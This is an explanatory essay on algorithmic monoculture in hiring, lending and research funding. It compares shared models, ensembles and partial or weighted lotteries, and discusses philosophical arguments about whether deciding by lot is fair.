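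Variation between firms' rankings also rewards people who can apply many times. In Peng and Garg's model, extra applications improve an applicant's chance of a job under polyculture, as extra entries do in a lottery, but not under monoculture. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulated market. When firms ranked people at random, applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who sent one. When every firm used the same language model, they were only about twice as likely.

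This advantage often goes to people who are already advantaged. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common Application, a shared form for applying to American colleges, showing that students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Differences in the number of applications people send also make it harder for firms and colleges to tell a strong applicant from a weaker one who applied more often, so polyculture selects the best people most reliably when everyone sends about the same number.

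Hedden and Raghavan give a similar example involving the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests. If half of colleges accept only the SAT and the other half accept only the ACT, a student with enough time and money can prepare for both and compete in two separate pools. If every college accepts either test, preparing for both helps much less. Monoculture would reduce that student's advantage, but it would also remove a way to get ahead through extra work.

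In the earlier example, studying also raised the average of all five tests more than drilling did. A shared score based on that average can therefore discourage gaming better than either system.

### Combining many evaluations into one

Such a combined score is an *ensemble*, and it can also improve accuracy. Hedden and Raghavan use ensembles to argue that monoculture need not lead to worse decisions than polyculture. A central algorithm with access to every firm's evaluation could make the same decisions the firms would have made separately. It can often do better, because it can use all the evaluations in every decision, while a separate firm uses only one.

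They tested this in simulated job markets with 1,000 candidates. The standard deviation of the scoring error was half that of the candidates' true values. Firms always hired the best people when they used the ensemble, which averaged all their scores. Averaging ten independent scores cuts the typical error by about two thirds. Polyculture did nearly as well, and a single shared score with the original amount of error did worst.

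The earlier example with two firms shows the same effect. If a vendor took a majority vote among three independent private rankings, the result would be right 89.6 percent of the time. Two firms sharing it would hire people worth 10.96 in total, the same as if each used its own ranking. With five rankings, the vote would be right 94.2 percent of the time and the total would rise to 11.42. The gain depends on the rankings making different mistakes, so a vote among language models that tend to choose the same wrong answers would improve accuracy much less.

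Ensembles can also be expensive. If one firm uses a personality test and another reads candidates' social media pages, a central vendor would have to do both. If the separate evaluations come from hiring managers, the vendor would need to ask all of them, which could defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the problem, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared model overlooks. Kleinberg and colleagues' bound partly supports this argument, but it also allows sizable losses.

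Hedden and Raghavan think perhaps the best objection to monoculture is that it can keep decision-makers from learning. Suppose most borrowers of a new type would repay, but by bad luck the first few default. Lenders that share all their records may stop lending to that type and never find out that they were wrong. Lenders with separate records are unlikely to all start with the same bad luck, so some would keep lending and learn that most of these borrowers repay. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for decision-makers who always choose whichever option looks best at the time. Over a long enough period, those who share information are more likely to misidentify the better of two options.

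This problem is smaller in hiring because firms cannot all hire the same person, so some have to try candidates further down the list. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of repeated hiring, polyculture still did better than ordinary monoculture. Firms using an ensemble that pooled their initial information hired better people than firms in a polyculture and learned about equally well who the best candidates were. Many online platforms also experiment by deliberately showing users some options that do not look best.

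However, pooling evaluations does not reduce exclusion at the screening stage. If ten employers use the same ensemble to screen the same applicants and each interviews the top quarter, the other 75 percent get no interview anywhere. The ensemble would make fewer mistakes about who belongs in the top quarter, but anyone it wrongly left out would be rejected by all ten employers.

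## Lotteries that break up correlated rejections

If employers that use the same model each fill some of their interview slots by lottery, a few of the applicants it wrongly ranks low will get an interview somewhere, even though nobody knows which rejections were mistakes. But each employer will also have to interview some weaker applicants. How much this weakens its interview pool depends mainly on who enters the lottery.

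### A lottery that everyone enters

Jain, Creel and Wilson start with a lottery weighted by merit or need. Jain and colleagues give each person i a score cᵢ between 0 and 1 for the strength of their claim to a place. The organization fills its places one at a time, and in each round a person's chance is

cᵢ / (total score of everyone not yet chosen).

Suppose people with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 compete for two places, which are drawn one at a time in a lottery weighted by score. In the first round, their chances are 50, 33 and 17 percent. Over both rounds, their chances of getting a place are 85, 73 and 42 percent. A fixed rule would always give the places to the first two people. The weights follow John Broome's view that a stronger claim deserves better odds but should not cancel a weaker one.

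This lottery lowers the success rate if the scores also predict who will do well. The two people with the highest scores would succeed 75 percent of the time on average, compared with 66.5 percent for those chosen by the weighted lottery. Most of the loss comes from giving the person who scored 0.3 a substantial chance against someone who scored 0.9.

### Drawing lots only near the cutoff

A partial lottery avoids most of this loss because people just above and just below a cutoff have similar scores. In one version that Jain and colleagues tested, the organization gives half its places to the people with the highest scores. It fills the rest by lottery from the next-highest scorers, with two people in the lottery for each remaining place.

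Suppose ten employers use the same ranking of the same 200 applicants, and each has 50 interviews to offer. Without a lottery, 150 applicants (75 percent) get no interview anywhere. With a partial lottery, each employer interviews the top 25 and draws 25 names from the next 50. Jain and colleagues would weight the draw by score, but if those 50 applicants have similar scores, each has roughly a one-in-two chance in each draw. Each then has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of losing all ten draws, so the systemic exclusion rate falls to 62.5 percent. With three employers, the chance of losing every draw would be one in eight, and the rate would be 65.6 percent.

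The rate can't go below 62.5 percent in this example because the bottom 125 applicants never enter a draw. The lottery therefore helps people whom the shared model slightly underrates, but not those it badly misjudges. A wider lottery would include more of them, but Jain and colleagues found that the loss grows faster than the amount of randomization.

They measured this trade-off in a simulation in which each decision-maker accepted a quarter of applicants. Most applicants had average claims, and each decision-maker saw applicants' claims with a small random error. Expected utility was the expected share of selected people who turn out well. With more than two decision-makers, giving up about 2 percent of expected utility cut the systemic exclusion rate by more than 20 percent. This figure is for the partial lottery that reduced exclusion most for that loss of utility, so a poorly chosen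 one would reduce it less.

Lotteries can also help when one decision affects the next. If a place on a training course makes someone a stronger candidate for the next course, a fixed rule may keep choosing the same people. Drawing lots for the early places spreads this advantage more widely.

### Using disagreement between retrained models

A decision can be uncertain even when a person's score is well above the cutoff, because the model might rank them much lower after retraining on slightly different data. Jain and colleagues therefore trained 11 versions of a model, each on half of the available training data. Anyone whom all 11 versions would select gets a place automatically. A lottery fills the remaining places from the others whom at least one version would select. In each round, a person's chance is proportional to the number of versions that selected them, so someone selected by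 eight versions has twice the chance of someone selected by four.

They tested this on records from 2003 on 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland who had not received help such as job training. The aim was to give scarce help to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year, as 44 percent of the group did. Each rule selected a quarter of the people. The last three columns show the share of those selected who stayed unemployed that long.

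| Type of model | Places drawn by lot | People in the draw | No lottery | Lottery weighted by disagreement | Lottery near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 6.8% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 15.0% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 39.0% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest averages many such trees. With the random forest, drawing lots for 32 percent of the places lowered the success rate by 0.2 percentage points. Choosing everyone at random would have given a success rate of about 44 percent, so the lottery removed only about 1 percent of the model's advantage over random selection. Single decision trees change much more than random forests when retrained. With single trees, the lottery covered nearly three quarters of the places and lowered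 the success rate by 1.4 points.

The lottery weighted by disagreement did better than an equally large lottery near the cutoff for all three types of model, probably in part because it used 11 versions of the model and so gained some of the extra accuracy of an ensemble. A fairer test of how much the randomness itself reduced performance would compare this lottery with averaging the 11 versions without a lottery.

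Jain and colleagues also tried drawing lots among people who were unlike most others in the data. The draw included 20 percent of people but only 1 to 3 percent of the places, and it lowered the success rate by 0.4 to 0.7 points. A lottery of the same size near the cutoff lowered it by about 0.1 points. Being unusual is therefore a worse basis for choosing who enters the draw than being near the cutoff, at least in these records.

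### Each organization needs its own draw

These lotteries reduce exclusion only if organizations hold separate draws. Suppose the ten employers in the earlier example leave the lottery to their vendor, which draws 25 names once and sends all ten the same list. The same 50 people then get all the interviews, and 75 percent of applicants still get none.

With the single draw, 75 applicants start with some chance of an interview instead of 50. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that shared models leave more people jobless, but they suggest that the complaint about monoculture might work better if it were about chances, because fewer people have any chance of a job under monoculture even if the same number end up without one. A vendor's single draw would partly meet that complaint, but the losers would still face ten rejections.

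A vendor that reused lottery results across employers, as pymetrics reused game results, would turn one unlucky draw into many rejections. To avoid this, the vendor has to make a new draw for each employer and keep the results out of applicants' stored scores.

Separate draws help less when each one gives an applicant only a small chance. Someone with a one-in-20 chance at each of ten employers has a 60 percent chance of losing every draw. A vendor could do better by coordinating the draws. If two employers each draw 25 names from the same 50 people, separate draws leave about a quarter of them without an interview. The vendor could instead assign 25 people to each employer, so that everyone gets one. This works only if the same people apply to both employers and both employers accept the arrangement.

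### Why chance adds no information

Lotteries can spread interviews more widely but cannot find the applicants whom a model has misjudged. The earlier example with two firms shows why. Three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0, and a shared ranking puts them in the right order 88 percent of the time and in reverse order otherwise. On average, the candidate ranked first is therefore worth 0.88 × 10 = 8.8, the second is worth 2, and the last is worth 0.12 × 10 = 1.2.

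If the firms hire the first two candidates, they expect a total of 10.8. Any lottery that sometimes replaces one of these candidates with the last one lowers the expected total. The table compares such a lottery with ways of bringing in new information. The private rankings are independent, and each is right 80 percent of the time.

| How the firms choose | Expected total value | Chance that nobody hires the best candidate |
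|---|---|---|
| Both use the shared ranking | 10.80 | 12% |
| Both use it, but the second firm flips a coin between the last two candidates | 10.40 | 6% |
| Each uses its own private ranking | 10.96 | 4% |
| One uses the shared ranking and the other a private one | 11.22 | 2.4% |
| Both use a majority vote of five private rankings | 11.42 | 5.8% |

The coin halves the chance that the best candidate goes unhired. But when the shared ranking is right, which is 88 percent of the time, the coin sometimes replaces a candidate worth 2 with one worth 0. A private ranking avoids this problem because it is usually right even when the shared ranking is wrong.

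Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that the earlier argument against coin flips also holds when candidates' quality is uncertain, as long as the decision-maker knows the probabilities. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify a lottery, but a lottery can be justified if the decision-maker doesn't trust those probabilities.

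### How research funders draw lots

Research funders have used partial lotteries for more than a decade. Goldberg and colleagues trace the practice to New Zealand's Health Research Council in 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019. The British Academy and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, among others, have since adopted it. Many funders use lotteries to save the time that review panels spend arguing over proposals of nearly equal quality. Supporters also hope lotteries will help unusual ideas and limit reviewers' biases.

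Many funders reject proposals below a minimum standard and draw lots among the rest with equal odds. An outstanding proposal can then lose to one that is barely good enough. A partial lottery with three tiers avoids this by accepting the best proposals automatically.

Three tiers still leave sudden jumps in people's chances. In an example from Goldberg and colleagues, eight proposals compete for two grants. The best proposal gets one, and the next two each have a one-in-two chance of getting the other. If one reviewer gives a fourth proposal one more point, it joins the middle tier. Its chance jumps from zero to one in three, and the chances of the other two in that tier each fall from one in two to one in three.

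Goldberg and colleagues looked for such jumps in real reviews from two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025, where reviewers score papers from 1 to 10. They simulated lotteries that gave a tenth of the accepted papers a talk slot. Changing one review score by one point could change a paper's chance of getting a slot by more than 0.3. This undermines one purpose of the lottery, to make small differences between reviewers matter less.

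Increasing the number of grants can also lower some proposals' chances of funding. The Swiss method estimates a range for each proposal's quality and sets a funding line at the estimated quality of the last proposal that the budget would cover. It funds proposals whose ranges lie entirely above the line, rejects those entirely below it and draws lots among the rest. When Goldberg and colleagues applied the method to real 2020 applications, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 lowered some proposals' chances from 0.75 to 0.524, because the extra grant moved the line down and brought more competitors into the draw.

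### A lottery without sudden jumps

Goldberg and colleagues propose the Clipped Linear Lottery, in which a candidate's chance rises in a straight line with their score:

chance = w × score + b,

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The organization chooses the slope w. It then sets b, which is the same for everyone, so that the chances add up to the number of places.

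Their example has four candidates, two places, a slope of 2 and b = −0.6. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 would fit these values.

| Score | 2 × score − 0.6 | Chance of a place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1 |

Suppose a more generous review raises the second candidate's score from 0.4 to 0.5. If b stayed the same, the chances would add up to more than two, so b falls to −0.7. The second candidate's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the third candidate's falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Nobody's chance changes by more than 0.1. Adding places can only raise b, so it never lowers anyone's chance.

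The draw must fill exactly two places while giving each candidate their assigned chance of selection. One way is to lay the candidates' chances end to end as segments on a line of length two, pick a random point between 0 and 1, and mark that point and the point one unit further on. The candidates whose segments contain the two marks get the places.

A gentler slope makes the lottery more stable but selects weaker candidates. Goldberg and colleagues prove that, for k places and n candidates, the total quality lost compared with simply choosing the highest scores is at most

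k(1 − k/n) / 4w.

With 25 places, 100 candidates and a slope of 2, the Clipped Linear Lottery loses at most 2.3 points in total, where a perfect candidate is worth 1. A slope of 10 lowers the limit to about 0.5. Drawing all 25 names with equal odds could lose up to 18.75 points. When scores are averages of reviews, no other equally stable rule can guarantee a loss below about three quarters of the Clipped Linear Lottery's limit in this example.

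The gentle slope also weakens the incentive to game. In the three-tier example, one more point brought a one-in-three chance of a grant, so faking that point would be worthwhile if it cost less than a third of the grant's value. With a slope of 2, raising a score by 0.1 increases a candidate's chance by at most 0.2, whatever the other candidates' scores. An organization that knows roughly what it costs to inflate a score can choose a slope that meets the condition for deterring gaming.

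### Drawing lots when ranges overlap

The Clipped Linear Lottery assumes that the gap between a 6 and a 7 is meaningful. Some organizations may not trust their scores enough to assume this. For them, Goldberg and colleagues designed MERIT, which uses a range for each candidate, such as the span from the lowest review score to the highest. The organization treats one candidate as better than another only if the first candidate's range lies entirely above the second's. When the ranges overlap, it treats either candidate as possibly better.

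Suppose two proposals with overlapping ranges compete for one grant. A fixed choice might be wrong, so in the worst case it never funds the better proposal. Flipping a fair coin gives the better proposal a one-half chance of funding, whichever it is. MERIT extends this reasoning to thousands of candidates. It sets the selection odds to maximize the average number of top candidates selected under the worst ranking that the ranges allow. It also never selects a candidate while rejecting another whose range lies entirely above the selected candidate's.

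In simulations using the Swiss funder's own probability model, MERIT chose about as many of the top proposals as the Swiss method. When Goldberg and colleagues instead assumed the worst possible order, MERIT chose up to 19 percentage points more of the top proposals than the Swiss method. Planning for the worst case is most useful when an organization has no reliable record of how its past choices turned out. An organization with a good probability model can do just as well on average without a lottery.

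How much MERIT leaves to chance depends heavily on how the organization estimates the ranges. For 353 Swiss proposals, ranges from the funder's statistical model put 12 (3.4 percent) in the draw. Ranges that allowed for any possible score wherever a panel member had not scored a proposal put 95 (26.9 percent) in the draw. An organization should therefore choose its estimation method before it sees the scores, or staff could widen a range to give a favored candidate a chance.

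MERIT also has sudden jumps, including some of the changes of more than 0.3 in the conference data. It suits organizations that mainly doubt whether different reviewers' scores are comparable, while the Clipped Linear Lottery better limits the influence of any one review.

### Learning from people the model would reject

Random acceptance can also show that a model is wrong, a benefit that a one-time comparison of costs leaves out. Without it, a lender may have no repayment data on whole groups of applicants, as *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows with records from LendingClub, an American online lender. In 2012, LendingClub received 390,644 applications and made 53,367 loans, but none went to the 180,903 applicants with recorded credit scores below 660. Its records from that year cannot show how many of those applicants would have repaid. If other lenders use the same cutoff, they won't find out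 either.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had rare data on this problem. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66 percent of these loans, compared with 39 percent of the loans Monedo approved in the usual way. The experiment therefore produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have.

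The random loans showed how misleading it can be to test a scoring model only on approved borrowers. Kozodoi and colleagues measured how often a model would rate a borrower who defaults as riskier than one who repays, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Estimates based only on normally approved loans were typically off by 0.12. In a separate simulation, such a test predicted that about 1 percent of approved loans would go bad, when the true figure was 21 percent.

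Lenders can correct some of this error without more random loans. Kozodoi and colleagues used an existing model to estimate each rejected applicant's chance of default, simulated possible outcomes many times and included them in the test. This cut the typical error from 0.12 to 0.01. They estimated that using the better test to decide how many applicants to accept would raise profit by about 8 percent. Adding estimated outcomes for some rejected applicants to the training data brought in about $3 per loan, compared with $29 from better testing. But they could check that these methods worked on real borrowers only because Monedo had made the random loans.

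Hiring has the same problem, because an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in an interview. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications for professional jobs at a large American company, whose recruiters rejected about 95 percent of them before the interview stage. They compared the recruiters' choices with those of two models. One selected the applicants it predicted were most likely to be hired after an interview. The other also favored applicants about whom it was uncertain, by ranking them on

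predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction.

For example, an applicant with a predicted chance of 10 percent and an uncertainty of 5 points scores 19.8. One with a predicted chance of 12 percent and an uncertainty of 2 points scores 15.9, so the less certain applicant gets the interview. If such applicants do well, the model will then predict higher chances for people like them.

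| Who chose the interviewees | Interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model that used only predictions | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model that also explored | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring model's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the other model's, but it still did far better than the recruiters. Li and colleagues did not run either model live. For applicants the company had never interviewed, they inferred the results from similar people it had interviewed. They also measured success by whether the company hired someone, so the models could have learned to copy biases in its interviews. Exploration is less useful when a company already has plenty of data and its applicants change little over time.

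The exploring model does not use chance, so ten employers that ran it on the same data would pick the same unfamiliar applicants, and the rest would still face ten rejections. Over time, it could correct a mistake that all ten employers share, but a lottery with separate draws would spread interviews better while the mistake lasts.

Random acceptance also makes the results easier to interpret. If an organization records each person's chance of acceptance, it can weight the outcomes as the tax authority did with its audits. A partial lottery or a Clipped Linear Lottery provides no outcomes for people below its lower limit, because they have no chance of acceptance. A small separate draw among the lowest scorers would provide some.

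The same idea applies to choosing which insurance claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers can learn the wrong signs of fraud if they investigate only the most suspicious claims. It recommends choosing claims with probability proportional to their predicted risk, and its simulations suggest that a model trained on claims chosen this way learns the right signs over time.

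Limited exploration need not hurt performance much. In a simulation of debt collection, *JUBILEE* (2026) found that making 8 percent of decisions exploratory lowered a collector's performance score by about 0.5 percent. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes that lenders limit exploration to control its cost. It also shows that a lender that never explores can end up with too high a cutoff and accept too few people from minority groups.

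### Alternatives to a lottery

Employers could reduce shared mistakes by buying from different vendors. This helps less if the vendors' models make similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found language models do. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that standard training often fails to produce different models even when equally accurate ones exist. The paper aims to limit how often accurate models are wrong about the same case.

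Employers could also choose at random from a set of models. Suppose two firms each pick one of five private rankings at random. One time in five they pick the same one, so the expected total is 10.77, slightly less than the 10.96 they would get by always using different rankings. If an employer picks a new model at random for each applicant, the applicant's chance of acceptance equals the share of models that would accept them. This is close to the lottery weighted by disagreement, but it doesn't guarantee that the employer fills a fixed number of places.

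An ensemble makes better use of the same models. In the example, a majority vote of five rankings gave the highest total, but the best candidate was more likely to go unhired than when each firm used its own ranking. Employers could also share a more accurate combined score and each hold a separate lottery among applicants near the cutoff, which would reduce both the number of mistakes and how often employers make the same ones.

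Raising a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its answers are, is a weaker option. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) had models decide whether a borrower should take on more debt, repay some or do nothing. Two independent runs gave the same answer in 92 percent of decisions, so asking the same model again may change few rejections. A higher temperature would probably change more of them, but the employer wouldn't know each applicant's odds without running the model many times.

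Even with known odds, a temperature setting is a poor way to run a lottery. Goldberg and colleagues tested a rule that applies the usual temperature formula to candidates' scores, which gives even the weakest candidates some chance of selection. At every level of stability they tested, this rule selected worse candidates on average than the Clipped Linear Lottery. An employer that wants some randomness in its decisions would do better to average several runs of the model into a steady score and then draw lots among candidates near the cutoff.

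## Whether deciding by lot is fair

A lottery near the cutoff will sometimes accept the weaker of two applicants and reject the stronger. A fixed rule avoids this but gives the weaker applicant no chance, even if the difference is tiny. Which is less fair depends on what the decision-maker owes each applicant.

### Claims and chances

John Broome's 1990 article "Fairness" made an influential case for lotteries, and the weighted lottery described earlier is based on his view. Broome says a person has a *claim* to a good if others owe it to them, perhaps because of need, merit or an agreement. He takes fairness to mean satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

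When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, only one can get it, but tossing a coin gives them equal chances. Broome argues that if equal claims deserve equal chances, a patient whose claim is only slightly weaker should still get some chance. This is the argument for a weighted lottery instead of always giving the kidney to the patient with the stronger claim.

On this theory, throwing the kidney away would be perfectly fair, because both patients would get nothing. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains that Broome can accept this because fairness is only one part of morality. People's claims also ought to be met, and saving a life is worth some unfairness. A lottery is therefore a compromise, less fair than giving the kidney to nobody but fairer than giving it to one patient without a lottery.

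Piller also rejects a common reading of Broome, that a chance of the good partly satisfies a person's claim to it. A lottery for a kidney partly satisfies the demand for equal treatment, but the loser still doesn't get the kidney. By the same reasoning, an employer cannot tell an applicant who lost a draw that having had a chance was compensation.

### When one claim is much stronger

Weighted lotteries look worse when one claim is much stronger than the other. Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, imagines that one patient needs a medicine to survive and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life matters about 1,000 times as much as a finger, a proportional lottery would give the second patient roughly one chance in 1,000. Hooker sees no reason to take even that risk with the first patient's life. Hooker also thinks that if one person deserves a good four times as much as another, giving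 it to the first person without an 80–20 draw is completely fair.

Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, limited to people with similar claims. They would draw lots between patients with survival chances of 51 and 49 percent, but not between patients with chances of 99 and 1 percent.

Piller argues that Broome's own theory leads to the same limit, because it requires weighing the unfairness of denying the weaker claim any chance against the unfairness of risking that it wins. When fair odds would be 51–49, choosing the stronger claim outright takes a 49 percent chance away from someone, while a win for the weaker claim would be only slightly unfair. At 90–10, it takes away only a 10 percent chance, and a win for the weaker claim would be much more unfair. Broome's theory does not specify the exact odds at which choosing outright becomes less unfair than a lottery, so people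 have to judge that.

Limiting the lottery to near-equals handles the finger example but does not fully answer Hooker, who accepts lotteries only for equal claims. On Hooker's simpler explanation, these lotteries are fair because equal chances are the best substitute when equal outcomes are impossible. That gives no support to a lottery between claims with strengths of 51 and 49.

Hedden and Raghavan also object that Broome gives no argument for weighted lotteries and merely finds them plausible. Piller, however, points to an argument in a 1984 article by Broome. If lotteries were right only for exact ties, the smallest difference between two claims would outweigh all the fairness a lottery brings, and fairness seems too important for that. Piller finds this convincing but admits it would not persuade someone like Hooker, who denies that a lottery brings any fairness unless the claims are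 equal.

### From claims to predicted scores

Broome's examples mostly assume that we know how strong each claim is. Jain and colleagues apply the theory to decisions in which a model has to estimate the strength of each claim. In their Swiss example, a person's claim to job training depends on how long that person would stay unemployed without it, which nobody can know in advance.

A model's records may contain too little information to tell people apart. In one data set that researchers often use to predict income, 95 percent of people have the same recorded features as people in both the high-income and low-income groups. Jain and colleagues argue that always choosing the people with the highest scores in such cases may amount to stereotyping, because it judges them by what others with similar records did.

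A narrow gap in scores is weak evidence of which applicant has the stronger claim. Suppose two applicants score 51 and 49, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If nothing else distinguishes them, the probability that the applicant with 51 has the stronger claim is only 61 percent. With scores of 60 and 40, the probability that the higher scorer has the stronger claim would be over 99 percent.

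Hooker could reply that 61 percent is still better than a coin toss. But the uncertainty makes the fixed rule harder to defend as fair, because the applicant who scored 49 cannot get the place despite a 39 percent chance of having the stronger claim.

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood raise the practical objection that we can rarely calculate how strong people's claims are, and that a lottery with the wrong weights is unfair. Jain and colleagues reply that every way of allocating scarce goods has this problem, including a fixed ranking. Sharadin, in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, also thinks the objection fails. A partial lottery with equal odds needs less precision than a weighted one, since the organization only has to decide whose claims are too close to rank.

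### Whether some chance is always fairer than none

Critics of algorithmic monoculture sometimes complain that a shared model gives each applicant a chance of success of either 0 or 1, whereas a variety of models would give many applicants a chance in between. Hedden and Raghavan reply that these intermediate chances can be further from the fair chances than 0 or 1 would be.

Suppose Broome is right and two candidates should have chances of 90 and 10 percent. A fixed rule gives them 100 and 0, so each chance is off by 10 percentage points. A coin flip gives them 50 and 50, so each is off by 40. If the chances should instead be 60 and 40 percent, the fixed rule is off by 40 points and the coin flip by only 10. The two are equally far off when the chances should be 75 and 25 percent.

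This is a good objection to leaving people's chances to whatever mix of models employers happen to use. It is weaker against deliberate randomization, because an organization that runs its own lottery can set the odds at 90–10 or limit a coin toss to close cases.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as having a chance. Kathleen Creel, one of Jain's co-authors, argues that applicants have a chance only if the algorithm's score guarantees that a person will consider them. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying a sports team that misses the playoffs never had a chance of winning the championship. In their view, the team had a chance when the season began, just as an applicant had one while preparing the application.

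Both descriptions can be right, because they refer to different moments. Before applying, people don't know how the model will score them, so from their point of view they have a chance. Once they have applied, a fixed rule gives anyone below the cutoff no chance. With a lottery, people near the cutoff still have a chance after the model has scored them.

Some philosophers think that chances have no moral importance of their own and that only outcomes matter. Hedden and Raghavan mention this view but don't rely on it. Someone who holds this view can still support a lottery for its effects, such as less gaming or fewer people being rejected everywhere they apply, but not because the lottery treats people more fairly.

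### One arbitrary rejection or many

Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made a different case for randomization in 2022. They begin by claiming that an employer or lender that rejects someone for an arbitrary reason does not usually wrong that person.

They call a decision arbitrary when it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. Suppose the few graduates of one college in a lender's records all happened to default, so the lender's model learns to refuse everyone from that college. The lender loses money by turning away good borrowers, but it has no duty to those borrowers to maximize its own profit, so its inefficiency does not wrong them.

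An employer may still wrong applicants if it invites them to rely on published criteria and then uses others. Rejecting someone because of race is also wrong, but the wrong is the discrimination, which may even serve the employer's aims. Creel and Hellman focus on private employers and lenders, and public bodies may have stricter duties to give reasons.

The moral position changes when a whole sector uses the same rule, because graduates of that college would then struggle to get a loan anywhere. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of an important part of life needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even an accurate rule might not justify the exclusion, since its accuracy mainly benefits the companies that use it. They therefore want decisions to be less uniform, whether or not the shared rule is arbitrary.

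*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of *bottlenecks*, the narrow points people must pass through to reach opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. Fishkin's main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a society that gives all its rewards to warriors and selects them with a single test at age 16. Even if the test were perfectly accurate and every child had the same training, people with other talents could complain that there was only one way to succeed.

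A lottery would do little about that complaint. Drawing lots among the teenagers near the pass mark would make the test less decisive, but the society would still reward only warriors. More kinds of rewarding work, or several different tests, would help people whose talents the original test does not measure.

The case against uniform decisions also depends on how much a lottery reduces exclusion. Creel argues elsewhere that people shut out by a shared system can reasonably reject it if an alternative that imposes little burden would shut out fewer people, not just different people. As in the earlier dispute over exclusion, this argument is stronger for interviews than for a fixed number of jobs.

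### Removing arbitrariness or spreading it

Other researchers see chance as the problem. They study *predictive multiplicity*, the disagreement between equally accurate models described earlier, which means a random seed can determine a person's result. Jain and colleagues review this work, including Hsu and Calmon's argument that simply picking one of the models is unfair. Adding one other person's record to the training data, or removing it, can also radically change someone's prediction.

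The researchers propose changing the training so that its result depends less on chance, revising the models until they agree about each person, or making no prediction where the models disagree. These remedies all treat dependence on a seed as a defect to remove, while Creel and Hellman would add more randomness.

An example adapted from Creel and Hellman shows how the two approaches differ. Ten qualified people apply for jobs, along with many unqualified ones. Two equally accurate models each reject all the unqualified applicants and one qualified one, but model 1 rejects Ana and model 2 rejects Ben. If ten employers all use model 1, all ten reject Ana. If each employer tosses its own coin to choose a model, each still makes exactly one mistake, but Ana has only about one chance in 1,000 of being rejected by all ten, and so does Ben.

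Averaging the two models gives Ana and Ben the same middling score, below the other eight. Their scores no longer depend on which model is used, but this doesn't settle who should get an interview. If every employer has nine interviews to offer, Ana and Ben compete for the last one. A fixed tie-break, such as alphabetical order, would give Ana that interview at all ten employers and Ben none.

Both sides can agree that a vendor's random seed should not decide Ana's prospects at ten employers. They disagree about what to do when equally good models still give different answers about the same person. Researchers who want to remove multiplicity want, above all, for a person to get the same answer whichever model the organization happened to train. Creel and Hellman care more about avoiding the same mistake everywhere, and accept that two employers may give the same person different answers.

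If better data or a human review can show whether Ana or Ben is the stronger candidate, it should come before a lottery. Drawing lots too early would excuse a careless model. But a human reviewer can't add a tenth interview, and someone still has to choose when there is nothing useful left to learn. A lottery with published odds and a separate draw for each employer is then easier to defend than using an undisclosed random seed or alphabetical order.

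### What a draw costs individuals

A lottery gives different outcomes to people who are the same in every relevant way. In the earlier example, each employer drew 25 names from 50 applicants near the cutoff. Any two of those applicants have a 51 percent chance of getting different results, even if their applications are identical. If one is slightly stronger, there is about a 26 percent chance that the stronger one loses while the weaker one wins.

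The draw gives identical applicants the same chance but different outcomes, and the employer cannot point to any difference between the winner and the loser. A fixed number of places can cause the same problem without a lottery. If 30 people tie for 20 places, 10 of them must lose to people with equal scores.

Randomization mainly disadvantages people just above the old cutoff. In the same example, the 25 applicants who would have been certain of an interview now have a one-in-two chance, as do the 25 below them, who would have had none. Across ten employers, each of the first 25 can expect five interviews instead of ten but is still almost certain to get at least one. They don't have these repeated chances when a single employer offers a rare opportunity.

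Equal chances are also not enough to make a process acceptable. Piller imagines a teacher who marks essays by rolling dice. The students all get the same treatment, but they can rightly complain that nobody assessed their work. Applicants can make a similar complaint about an employer that draws names before reading any applications. That complaint is harder to make if the employer assesses everyone first and draws lots only among applicants it cannot rank against each other.

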